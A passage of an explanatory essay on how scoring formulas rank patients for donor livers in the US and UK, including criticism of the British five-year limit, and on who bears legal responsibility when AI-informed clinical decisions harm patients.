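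An explicit rule makes these problems easier to find. Researchers can run it on past patients, as they did when they removed race from the kidney index, or simulate its effects before anyone adopts it. Patients can check whether the hospital entered their details correctly. People who think the weights are wrong can argue for changing them for everyone. Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the fault in the care-management algorithm because it gave every patient a score they could compare with the patient's health. The same bias would have been much harder to correct in thousands of unrecorded judgements.

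American lung allocation gives some evidence that explicit rules can also work better in practice. Before 2005, patients moved up the list mainly by waiting. The review cites a study that compared 2004 with 2007, after a score had replaced the queue. The waiting list shrank by 54%, the median wait fell from almost three years to less than 141 days, and deaths on the list fell by 31%. Other changes over those years may have contributed, and another study found that one-year survival after a transplant got worse, probably because sicker patients were receiving lungs. The earlier system was also a rule, though a cruder one, so these figures are stronger evidence for choosing a rule carefully than for simply having one.

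People can still influence decisions made by rules. A doctor who knows which test results raise a patient's score may order those tests more often, or describe the patient's condition as favorably to the patient's claim as the form allows. Rules also fail in cases their designers did not foresee, which may be why 87.2% of the British participants wanted a transplant committee to be able to override an AI's allocation decision.

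How much a power to override the ranking would undermine the rule depends on how the committee may use it. A committee that finds an outdated blood test can correct the input and run the ranking again, which leaves the agreed values intact. If it moves patient C above patient A because its members care more about benefit than urgency, it replaces the public rule with its own for one patient. Requiring written reasons would help distinguish the two kinds of override. If the same reason kept appearing, the authority that sets the rule could decide whether to add it to the rule for everyone, including patients whose doctors had not thought to ask for an override.

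## What happened when scores began to rank patients for donor livers?

The United States has ranked patients for donor livers with a formula since 2002, and the United Kingdom has used a national formula since 2018. The American score measures urgency, while the British score measures how much a transplant would improve a patient's survival, but only over the first five years. Much of the criticism of the British system concerns that five-year limit.

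### The American score

Until 2002, American hospitals placed most patients in one of a few broad urgency classes, and patients in the same class moved up the waiting list largely by waiting longer. Someone whose liver was failing quickly could stay behind a person who had been stable for years. The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) replaced that system with a score that uses blood tests to estimate a patient's risk of dying within three months without a transplant.

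The original version used three test results: bilirubin, a pigment that a healthy liver removes from the blood; creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail; and the INR, which rises when blood takes longer to clot.

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and bilirubin and creatinine are in milligrams per decilitre. A patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.2 scores about 17. Doubling the creatinine would add almost 7 points, while doubling the bilirubin would add less than 3. Later versions added sodium, albumin and extra points for women.

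Doctors have less influence over these results than over the date a patient joins the list. But MELD doesn't account for how long anyone will live after a transplant, so patient A from the earlier example, who has about ten weeks to live, would probably come first. It also measures liver failure, not cancer, so a patient whose liver still works well can have a low score while a tumour grows too large for a transplant to cure.

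### How the British score works

Before 2018, the local transplant centre usually had first claim on a British donor's liver, and most centres gave it to their sickest suitable patient. A patient's chances therefore depended partly on where they lived. *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a set of slides from NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ allocation, describes the Transplant Benefit Score that replaced this arrangement.

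When a liver becomes available, software predicts each eligible patient's chance of being alive at each point over the next five years, both without a transplant and with that liver. At launch, the calculation used 21 facts about the patient, such as age, diagnosis and blood results, and 7 about the donor, such as age and cause of death. The version in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) uses 16 about the patient and 6 about the donor.

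The predictions come from Cox regression, a standard statistical method that starts from a baseline survival curve and adjusts it for each patient. If S₀(t) is the share of baseline patients alive at time t, and r is a patient's risk relative to theirs, the patient's predicted survival is

S(t) = S₀(t)^r

If half of the baseline patients are alive after five years, a patient with twice their risk has a 25% chance of being alive (0.5²). Statisticians chose the form of the equation and estimated r and S₀ from past records, and anyone with the formula can see how much weight each characteristic has. MELD was developed the same way, and both scores are statistical models more than machine learning in the modern sense.

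The Transplant Benefit Score is the area between the two survival curves, or the average time the liver would add within the five years. The curves in this invented example show how many of 100 similar patients would be alive at each point in time.

| Years from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average years lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With this liver | 100 | 92 | 90 | 88 | 86 | 85 | 4.5 |
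| Without it, patient D | 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Without it, patient E | 100 | 85 | 75 | 65 | 58 | 50 | 3.6 |

The liver would add 2.8 years for D and 0.9 for E, so D ranks higher.

Before using this ranking, the service offers the liver first to patients in immediate danger, then to certain children, some patients whose chronic disease has suddenly worsened, and those who also need another organ. If nobody in these groups takes the liver, a random draw sends it to the main adult list with a probability of 90%. Otherwise it goes to a separate list for people with rarer conditions, whom the service ranks by waiting time.

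On the main list, the software leaves out patients whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg, applies rules about blood groups, and ranks the remaining patients by score. The service offers the liver to the first patient, whose transplant centre has 45 minutes to respond and can accept the liver only for that patient. If the centre declines, the service offers the liver to the next patient.

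### What the five-year limit does

The limit changes the comparison between A, B and C from the earlier example, even though the predictions are still perfect.

| Patient | Full gain | Counted without a transplant | Counted with a transplant | Counted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 3.8 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

C still comes first, but C's lead over A has shrunk from 6.2 years to 0.2. If C could expect to live 1.3 years without a transplant instead of 1, C's counted gain would fall to 3.7 years and A would get the liver, even though a transplant would add 9.7 years to C's life. B would gain 8 years from a transplant, but none of them count toward B's score.

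Young patients lose most from the five-year limit on counted survival. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 62-year-old would live 1 year without and 12 with. The transplant would add 37 years for the younger patient and 11 for the older. Under the limit, the counted gains are 2 and 4 years, so the older patient ranks higher.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out another consequence in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The score was meant to measure benefit, but it ranks people largely by urgency. The software subtracts each patient's predicted survival without a transplant from their predicted survival with one. About 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so predicted survival with one is close to 4.5 years for most groups. The order therefore depends mostly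 on who would die soonest without a transplant.

The developers chose five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. A 20-year prediction is difficult because it has to rely on patients who had their operations decades ago or on extrapolation from newer ones. But Narayanan and colleagues report that a patient group warned in 2015, three years before the launch, that the limit would underestimate how much younger adults stood to gain.

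### Deaths on the waiting list

Before the launch, the developers simulated four ways of offering livers. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that the developers built the models without the records of the patients used in the simulation. NHS Blood and Transplant gave these results for 1,287 patients who joined the list in 2013, with livers from 629 donors.

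| Rule for offering livers | Died or became too ill | Years of life, all patients |
|---|---|---|
| Existing scheme | 93 | 4,581 |
| Urgency | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

Ranking by benefit prevented no more deaths than ranking by urgency and added only 75 years of life, or 1.4%. Ranking by urgency alone achieved almost nine tenths of the years that ranking by benefit gained over the existing scheme. Narayanan and colleagues likewise suspect that any lives the new scheme saved are due to better prediction of urgency, or to national sharing, which helped very sick patients in regions that had been short of livers.

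At first, the real results were close to what the simulation had predicted. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, a monitoring report from October 2025, gives yearly outcomes for adults who were not in the most urgent category. Combining the years gives these figures for the first year after joining the list.

| Joined the list | Died or became too ill | Had a transplant | Still on the list |
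|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 to March 2017 | 11% | 67% | 17% |
| March 2018 to March 2020 | 7% | 72% | 17% |
| March 2020 to March 2021 | 12% | 61% | 20% |
| March 2021 to March 2024 | 9% | 60% | 26% |

In the first two years of the scheme, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant fell by about a third. It rose in the first year of the pandemic, when the service suspended the ranking for more than three months and several centres later closed for a time. It has since settled at 8% or 9%, still lower than before 2018.

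The longer follow-up is less encouraging. Before the scheme, 13% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within two years of joining the list. That share fell to 9% in the scheme's first two years, but rose to about 12% among patients who joined between March 2021 and September 2023. A quarter of patients are now still on the list after a year, so the one-year figures miss some later deaths.

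These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the score, because national sharing began on the same day and the supply of livers and the mix of patients also changed over the decade. In the monitoring report, survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly, so the new ranking did not noticeably worsen results for recipients.

### The dispute over cancer and age

In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) described how the score treated patients with liver cancer. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the letter showed that the model predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers a patient's score. For most of the scheme's first three years, patients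 with cancer rarely received livers through the ranking.

The likely cause is that the developers fitted one model to 660 patients with cancer and another to 3,859 without. People with liver cancer often join the list because of the tumour, while their liver still works fairly well, so the patients with cancer may have been healthier in other respects. Each model could be accurate for its own patients and still give misleading scores when the service ranked both groups together. Finding the problem required running the same patient through both models, because inspecting the weights in either one would not reveal it.

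Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. A reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues summarises two of the paper's points. The first is that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This could justify a lower priority for some patients with cancer, because a transplant would help them less, but it does not explain why a tumour should lengthen anyone's predicted survival without a transplant. The second is that the new scheme had reduced deaths on the waiting list. This supports the scheme as a whole, but the scheme could have prevented deaths overall while treating one group badly.

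A *Financial Times* investigation in November 2023 made the complaint about age widely known. It told the story of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, who learned by accident that a score would decide her place in the queue. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

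Later modelling supports a weaker version of this claim. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, quotes a 2024 study by Attia and colleagues, which found that the score predicted more benefit for some older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the list than for many younger patients with severe disease.

After 2018, the allocation of livers shifted from younger to older patients. Death rates on the waiting list also became more equal across ages, which supports the scheme if patients should have similar chances of surviving the wait. The shift is harder to defend by the scheme's stated aim of increasing the years of life gained from each liver, because the years it leaves out of its count are mostly those that younger patients would gain.

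### Revisions and the 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant has changed the score twice in response to monitoring. On 4 October 2022 it updated the weights and the baseline survival curves. Narayanan and colleagues describe this update as correcting the bias against patients with cancer, but in April 2025 the seven patient organisations were still asking whether it had worked. On 23 May 2023 the service set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, although the factor had been statistically significant. Admission to hospital depends partly on local practice, so it is an awkward basis for a national ranking.

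In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes unintentionally changed how many patients appeared in the liver ranking. Staff at the service removed the untested change after eight days.

Neither revision extended the five-year limit. Narayanan and colleagues suggest three remedies for the age bias: collecting more data, adjusting the ranking to produce an age distribution that society considers fair, or leaving age out. They like the last option least. Two patients with the same blood results may have different risks of dying if one is 30 and the other 65, and a model without age would not reflect that difference. It would still leave out the decades that the younger patient stands to gain.

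A formal review of the scheme took place in 2025. PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile-duct disease that often starts in early adulthood, describes the main proposals in *NLOS*, its response to the review's draft report. The draft recommended a simpler score based on need, including quality of life and clinical factors beyond the usual measure of liver disease. The score would no longer use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients with certain diagnoses would receive standard extra points, anyone could calculate a patient's score with a public tool, and patients could appeal against their priority.

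This would move the United Kingdom back towards ranking patients by urgency. In the simulation on 2013 patients, leaving out the prediction of survival after transplant made the results only slightly worse, so a simpler score might save about as many lives if it predicts urgency equally well. Adding quality of life could help people who are miserable but not close to death, such as a patient in the joint statement whose constant itching made sleep almost impossible. But according to the draft, doctors lack validated tools for measuring it in these patients.

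The review was complete by December 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe was one of the doctors who had criticised the score in *The Lancet*. Progress may be slow, since PSC Support notes that some changes agreed under the existing scheme had not been put in place after more than five years.

### What more complex models could add

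Narayanan and colleagues call the British score "AI" because it comes from data and is too complicated for a doctor or patient to work out in their head. A reader of their essay objected that "AI" is a misleading name for Cox regression, and that the older British score was a statistical rule too. The reader is right about the method, but a patient who cannot find out why she is low on the list has the same problem whether the formula is a regression or a neural network.

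Researchers have proposed using machine learning to rank patients. OPOM, an American model from 2019, uses decision trees to predict which patients will die or become too ill for a transplant within three months. Decision trees can pick up combinations of factors that a weighted sum misses, such as a blood result that matters only when another is also abnormal. In a simulation using past American records, ranking patients with OPOM led to about 400 fewer deaths a year than ranking them with MELD.

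That is a large gain, and better prediction of urgency also produced most of the improvement in the British simulation. But a simulation depends on assumptions about how surgeons would respond to offers under the new ranking, and only actual use would test them. A more complex model would not remove the five-year limit, and it could make errors like the one about cancer harder to trace.

### Where clinicians still decide

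Clinicians decide who joins the list. British doctors apply national criteria, and a national appeals panel considers patients with urgent or complex conditions who do not meet these criteria. The panel can approve patients for the list, but it does not change their rank. Its approval rate alone cannot show whether access is fair, because the rate excludes patients whose doctors never appealed.

Doctors also supply the information used to rank patients. At the launch, NHS Blood and Transplant told centres to update every patient's details at least once every three months. A patient who gets worse after an update can stay too low on the list until the centre sends another.

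The surgeon can decline any liver after weighing its risks against those of waiting for a better one, and surgeons often do. In the scheme's first 90 months, excluding the period when the pandemic interrupted it, centres received 9,915 offers for named patients. Of these, 6,788 were for livers that surgeons eventually transplanted, but only 2,598 livers went to named patients on the two adult lists. Surgeons must therefore have declined many livers that another patient later received. Half of the patients who received named offers had one or two, but 69 had at least 11, and one had 34.

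Like override rates, these counts do not show whether the decisions were sound. A surgeon who often refuses offered livers may be rightly careful with frail patients, or may be too cautious.

When a liver has been refused several times, or time is running short, the service offers it to all interested centres, and the centre that accepts it can choose the recipient. Surgeons transplanted 777 of the 2,006 livers that went through this route.

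Centres have even more freedom with livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. These livers are outside the national ranking, so the local centre can give them to anyone on its list. They accounted for about a quarter of transplants from deceased donors in the scheme's first 90 months. Only 2,389 of the 6,623 transplants, a little over a third, used livers allocated by score to named patients on the main list.

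PSC Support calls this local discretion a lifeline, because it lets doctors help patients who wait too long under the national score. How much it helps varies with the centre's judgement and the number of donors in its area. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's policy, these livers also carry about twice the usual risk of failure. A young patient who ranks low may therefore have to accept a riskier organ to get a transplant sooner.

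OPTN, the network that runs American organ allocation, has a formal process for changing a patient's priority. Its *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board* explains that a hospital can request a different score when MELD misrepresents a patient's urgency. The board approves or denies the request, and the hospital can appeal. The board has operated since 2019, and OPTN's *Ongoing Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* reports that a committee regularly evaluates it.

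There is little direct evidence on whether these exceptions are fair, but people inside the system have raised the question. At a September 2025 meeting, a committee member argued that an exception score should reflect the patient's risk and not depend on which hospital applied or which reviewers considered the case (OPTN, 2025). The member proposed that a patient listed at two hospitals who wins an exception through one should automatically have the same score at the other. Colleagues replied that the patient's condition could change between the two listings.

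Reviewers' consistency can be checked by comparing the scores of patients who apply for an exception through two hospitals. If the same person received different scores on the same medical facts, the difference would have to come from the application or the reviewers. The comparison would leave out patients whose hospitals never asked for an exception.

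## Who is responsible when a decision informed by a model harms a patient?

When a surgeon declines a donor liver, the decision can be traced to that surgeon. Responsibility is harder to trace when a patient dies of sepsis after a model's alert failed to go off and a busy doctor did not examine her. The developer trained the model, the hospital bought it and set its threshold, and the doctor relied on it. Whether any of them is responsible depends on whether we mean blame, professional standing or compensation.

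Moral responsibility depends mostly on what people knew, or should have known, and what they could have done. A manager who had read that the alert missed one case in five and told nobody is more to blame than the doctor. Professional accountability is a clinician's duty to justify their work to an employer or a licensing body, which can require retraining or end a career. Legal liability determines who must pay compensation, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. For example, an employer must usually pay for an employee's negligence, which lawyers call vicarious liability.

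A doctor who signs 50 AI-drafted reports without reading them has behaved badly and could face discipline, but no patient has a claim if the reports all turn out to be correct. In the sepsis case, the hospital might have to compensate the family even if everyone agreed that the doctor did as well as anyone could with so many patients.

### Following or rejecting the advice

Most claims against clinicians are for negligence. Phillips (2026) explains in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* that a court asks who owed the patient a duty of care, what standard they had to meet, whether they fell short of it, and whether that caused the harm. The standard for a clinician is roughly what a competent colleague would have done with the same information at the time, so a decision can be wrong without being negligent.

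Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital with a severe headache, and an AI system reads her brain scan before the doctor decides whether to send her home.

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed it | Usually no harm to claim for | The court asks whether it was reasonable to rely on the advice |
| Doctor rejected it | The court asks whether it was reasonable to reject the advice | Usually no harm to claim for |

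If a model correctly detects a bleed and the doctor acts on it, the patient may still suffer a complication of surgery. To win a claim, she would have to show that a competent doctor would not have operated, or that the surgeon operated badly. The doctor's legal position is weaker if the model's advice was correct but unusual, such as a dose well above the guideline. If the patient does badly, other doctors may testify that they would never have given that dose. Clinicians therefore have a legal reason to follow a model mainly when it recommends what they would have done anyway.

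If the AI wrongly reports a bleed and the doctor rejects the finding, the patient avoids needless treatment. But the doctor may still miss the correct diagnosis. If the doctor sends the patient home with an untreated brain infection, a court would judge that decision as it would any other decision by a doctor.

If the AI misses a bleed and the doctor sends the patient home, the software's negative result is not by itself a defence. The court would ask whether a competent doctor would have seen the bleed, whether the patient's symptoms contradicted the AI's report, and whether the developers had tested the tool on similar patients. Relying on the tool is not automatically negligent, since doctors rely every day on laboratory results that they cannot check themselves. The comparison is imperfect because the doctor still has to interpret a potassium level, while an AI that reports "no bleed"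 has already done some of the interpreting.

If the AI flags a real bleed and the doctor dismisses the warning, the patient's lawyer can show the court a record of it. The doctor might reply that the tool often raised false alarms and that the scan looked normal to a competent reader. This defence would be more convincing if the doctor had written down at the time why they disagreed.

The claimant must also prove that the doctor's carelessness caused the harm, so a claim can fail even when the doctor was careless. Suppose prompt treatment would have lowered a patient's risk of death from 40% to 30%, but treatment was delayed and she died. About 30 of every 40 patients who die after such a delay would have died anyway, so the chance that the delay caused her death is about one in four. A court that requires proof that the delay more likely than not caused her death could reject the claim.

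The doctor has to follow or reject the software's advice before anyone knows whether it is right, and can face a claim either way. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) warns of this problem. Medical Protection, a not-for-profit organisation that supports doctors and dentists facing claims, has an interest in the outcome, but the problem it describes follows from how negligence works. Switching the software off may not entirely remove the risk of a claim. 5RB's *Liability for AI harms legal statement published* reports that a recent statement on English law also considers possible liability for not using AI. Once most competent doctors use a tool, a doctor who does not may have to explain why.

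Nobody knows yet how often courts will find clinicians negligent in such cases. Phillips notes that there is no body of case law applying negligence to medical AI in England and Wales, so doctors, hospitals and manufacturers cannot be sure what standard they have to meet. Courts take account of guidance from professional bodies, so that guidance could help define what a reasonable doctor should check before accepting a model's advice.

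### Mock jurors and the missed brain bleed

Few malpractice cases reach a public verdict, because most settle first, so researchers have presented invented cases to members of the public. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes an experiment, published in June 2025, in which a hypothetical radiologist missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* quotes the one question that the 1,334 participants, all adults living in the United States, answered: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" A "no" counted as siding with the patient.

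The researchers randomly varied what participants read about AI. These are the results for the brain bleed.

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

Participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when the AI had found the bleed. When the AI had missed it, the radiologist was little protected unless participants also learned how rarely the AI missed anything. The difference between 56.3% and 50.0% could easily be due to chance, since the groups averaged only about 130 people. The lung cancer results followed the same pattern. When the AI found the cancer, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with about 64% when the AI missed it or was not involved. When the AI missed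 the cancer and participants were told its error rate, 56.4% sided with the patient.

Participants in a fifth group read that AI had found the abnormality but that half of its positive results were false. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, says stating error rates made participants more sympathetic to the radiologist. He suspects that people otherwise tend to assume AI gets everything right.

A high rate of false alarms may not help the radiologist's defense. If half of the scans that the AI flags show a real bleed, the radiologist has a strong reason to look carefully at each flagged scan, and a patient's lawyer could use the same figure to argue that the radiologist ignored a serious warning.

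The radiologist has a better argument from cases that never reach a court. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans, of which 50 show a bleed. The radiologist confirms 49 of the bleeds and dismisses 48 of the 50 false alarms. The radiologist was therefore right in 48 of 49 dismissals, but a jury will hear only about the missed bleed. A juror who knows only that case cannot tell whether the radiologist habitually ignores the software or is usually right to overrule it.

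The same researchers later tested whether verdicts change when the radiologist also reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports on this second experiment, published in March 2026, in which 282 people read about the brain bleed. In both versions, the AI flagged the scan as abnormal and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. Nearly 75% of participants thought a radiologist who read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, had failed in their duty, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

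The second reading made no difference to the patient in this story, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. A hospital that adopted the practice might therefore reduce its legal risk more than its errors. In the mammography study by Pesapane and colleagues, reading first did little to stop radiologists from following wrong recommendations. It also takes extra time.

Both experiments leave out most of a trial, including expert witnesses, discussion among jurors and the question of whether the error caused the harm. The results are more relevant to the United States than to England, where judges rather than juries decide negligence claims against doctors. The percentages do not predict real verdicts, but the effects of AI within each experiment are large enough that an American hospital's lawyers would probably consider them when deciding whether to settle.

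Fear of a lawsuit can also change how doctors treat patients. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients suffer through extra scans, tests and anxiety. Suppose a needless follow-up test does 1 unit of harm and finding a bleed brings 9 units of benefit. The treatment threshold, the risk above which the test is worthwhile, is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If missing a bleed that the AI had flagged would also do the radiologist the equivalent of 10 units of harm, the radiologist's own threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9 + 10), or 5%. Patients with a risk between 5% and 10% then get a test that does them more harm than good on average, because it protects the radiologist.

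### Rules that rely on a clinician's review

American regulators treat some decision support as a medical device, which may need clearance before sale, and leave the rest outside device regulation. A federal law, the 21st Century Cures Act, makes the distinction partly by whether a clinician can review the reasons for the advice. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency applies the law. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

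- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns such as a continuous heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health care professional's decision or makes recommendations to that professional, as opposed to a patient.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

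The first criterion excludes software that reads X-rays or mammograms, however well it explains its output. The fourth matters most for responsibility. The FDA recommends that developers identify the intended patients and the information the software uses, and explain in plain language how they built and tested the software. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data for each patient.

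One of the FDA's examples shows how much explanation the agency expects. A program uses a patient's records and latest mammogram report to list options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and published a summary of its performance. The FDA still considers the program a device because the developers do not adequately disclose what information it uses, whether they tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. A doctor could know that the program usually works well and still have no way to review its advice for a particular patient.

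Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the advice. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias. It classifies software as a device if the software detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts a clinician. However, the Epic Sepsis Model did not go through clearance, according to Cognizant. The guidance describes the FDA's current thinking and is not binding, so a company can still argue that the law exempts its product.

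The boundary between urgent and other decisions is unclear. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA moved its restriction on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth in January without explaining when a decision is "time critical". The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from ordinary clinical information, but it does for software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. These examples help a little, but they don't make clear how the FDA would treat software that predicts the risk over the next week.

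The European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to make effective human oversight possible, rather than exempting the system because a person can check it. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including many medical devices.

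Some American states require a clinician to make the decision when an insurer refuses to pay for care. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care as not medically necessary. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that decision, considering the patient's records and circumstances. This reviewer works for or with the insurer and may never meet the patient, so this safeguard differs from review by the patient's own doctor.

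### Whether clinicians can do the review

All these rules give a clinician or another trained person the power to disagree, but they do not ensure a useful review. Software can qualify under the FDA's test because it enables a careful doctor to review its advice, even if most doctors click past the explanation. The evidence that clinicians often fail to catch wrong advice, sometimes even when they have plenty of time, suggests that this problem is real.

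The workload can make a full review impossible. In the earlier example of 1,000 inpatients, the sepsis alert flagged 135. If a doctor spent five minutes on each alert, examining the patient's records and the reason for the alert, the reviews would take more than 11 hours. At 30 seconds each, they would take just over an hour, but the doctor could do little more than glance at the latest results.

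An insurer's reviewer faces a similar problem. If software recommends 200 denials in an eight-hour shift, the reviewer has 2.4 minutes for each, without breaks. A law can require a physician to sign every denial but still let the insurer decide how many each physician has to sign.

A doctor can check whether the software used the right blood result, or whether a recommendation matches the guideline it cites. Even with more time, the doctor would find it much harder to check how a model combined hundreds of variables into one risk estimate. The doctor can form an independent opinion from the patient's records, but that largely repeats the work the software was meant to reduce. A doctor reviewing one patient at a time is also unlikely to notice drift, which the hospital and the developer are better placed to detect.

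Clinicians can most realistically review recommendations when there are few of them, the decision can wait, and the reasons are short enough to read. The FDA gives the example of software that lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a guideline. A kidney specialist could check that before an appointment. The FDA is right to treat a sepsis alarm differently, as a medical device, but the doctor who receives the alarm still has to respond within minutes and may still face a negligence claim if the response is wrong.

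A fair division of responsibility would consider what each party could check. The doctor could be held responsible for ignoring symptoms that contradicted the advice, the hospital for using a tool on the wrong patients or giving staff no time to review its output, and the developer for faulty software or misleading claims about it. An American case shows how hard it can be to separate these failures in court.

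### The heart-screening case in Alabama

The Alabama Supreme Court's judgment of 26 May 2023 in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia) concerns the death of Joshua Sampson at 29. His father had died the previous year of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. In August 2015, Sampson went to Isaac Health, a clinic owned by two family doctors. It offered a package of up to 31 tests under licence from HeartWise.

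The clinic's staff did the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into its software. The software labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal" according to protocols that a university researcher had developed. The court did not describe the software as machine learning, but the division of work resembles that of many newer systems. No independent doctor reviewed the data before HeartWise returned its report.

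The report labelled the ultrasound measurements of Sampson's heart as normal. One of the clinic's doctors had read Sampson's heart tracing as normal and reviewed the report, but testified that nobody interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner told him, in effect, that he was healthy. He collapsed on 5 October 2015 and died the same day. A private autopsy attributed his death to a congenital disease that thickens the heart muscle.

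His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its doctors. The trial court ended the whole case without a trial, but the Supreme Court revived part of it.

| Allegation | Supreme Court's decision |
|---|---|
| Negligence by the clinic and its doctors | Revived |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived |
| Fraud by the clinic | Dismissal upheld |
| Negligence by HeartWise | Dismissal upheld |

The court revived the negligence claim against the clinic and doctors because they had never asked the trial court to dismiss it, so Alicia Sampson had not had to defend it. The court did not decide whether the clinic or doctors had been negligent.

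HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray, a tool whose results doctors interpret for themselves, and its licence agreement left final decisions about patients' care to the clinic. The court used that agreement to identify HeartWise's responsibilities, which included entering the measurements correctly and having accurate protocols. Alicia Sampson had not alleged that HeartWise failed at either. She had alleged failures of diagnosis, interpretation and referral, which were the doctors' work. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) attributes the company's escape from liability to the agreement, but this account is incomplete because the outcome also depended on what Sampson had alleged.

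She also lacked expert evidence against the company. The cardiologist who testified for her said that the program was for people in their fifties, and that the clinic should never have used it for a man of 29. He said he was criticising the clinic, not HeartWise. On appeal, she argued that HeartWise had designed the program negligently, but she had not included this in her complaint and her experts had not said it. Finally, her negligence claims concerned medical care, for which Alabama has a separate malpractice statute, and she had conceded that the statute did not cover HeartWise.

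The ruling therefore does not establish that a software company can avoid liability for negligence by stating that the doctor decides. The outcome might have been different if an expert had testified that the protocols wrongly classed Sampson's measurements as normal. A patient suing over a machine-learning model would need similar evidence, and might find it harder to get because the developer holds the model and the records used to train it.

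The fraud claim survived because of how HeartWise had advertised its program. The company promised in its brochure to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", and Sampson's widow alleged that it claimed to detect and prevent heart attacks. His mother testified that the family had probably looked at the website together before booking. The court decided a jury could conclude that the website had helped persuade him. One justice disagreed, noting that Sampson had written on a clinic form that he heard about it from his sister. The court sent the case back without deciding whether HeartWise's claims were false or had caused his death.

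A company takes a legal risk if it sells its product as comprehensive but calls it a mere aid when defending a lawsuit. Sampson's care failed in practice because a screening program unsuited to his age replaced an examination by a heart specialist. The doctors had authority over his care, but nobody had looked at the images that might have led them to use that authority.

### The liability sink and proposals for reform

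Critics of the present arrangement argue that it turns clinicians into liability sinks, who bear the legal blame for a system's errors while having little control over it. A doctor usually does not choose the software, cannot inspect the model and may have only a few minutes to assess its advice. But the doctor made the final decision, is named in the record and is a familiar kind of defendant. A patient may find it much harder to sue the developer, which Phillips notes could be insolvent or in another country.

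Contracts can strengthen this tendency. The Law Society of Ireland's *Liability 'gap' in AI health guidance* (2026) reports Medical Protection's warning that AI suppliers sometimes limit or exclude responsibility for how their systems perform. A contract can also contain an indemnity, under which the hospital agrees to cover the supplier's losses. If a court then finds the supplier liable and orders it to pay a patient, the hospital may have to reimburse the supplier.

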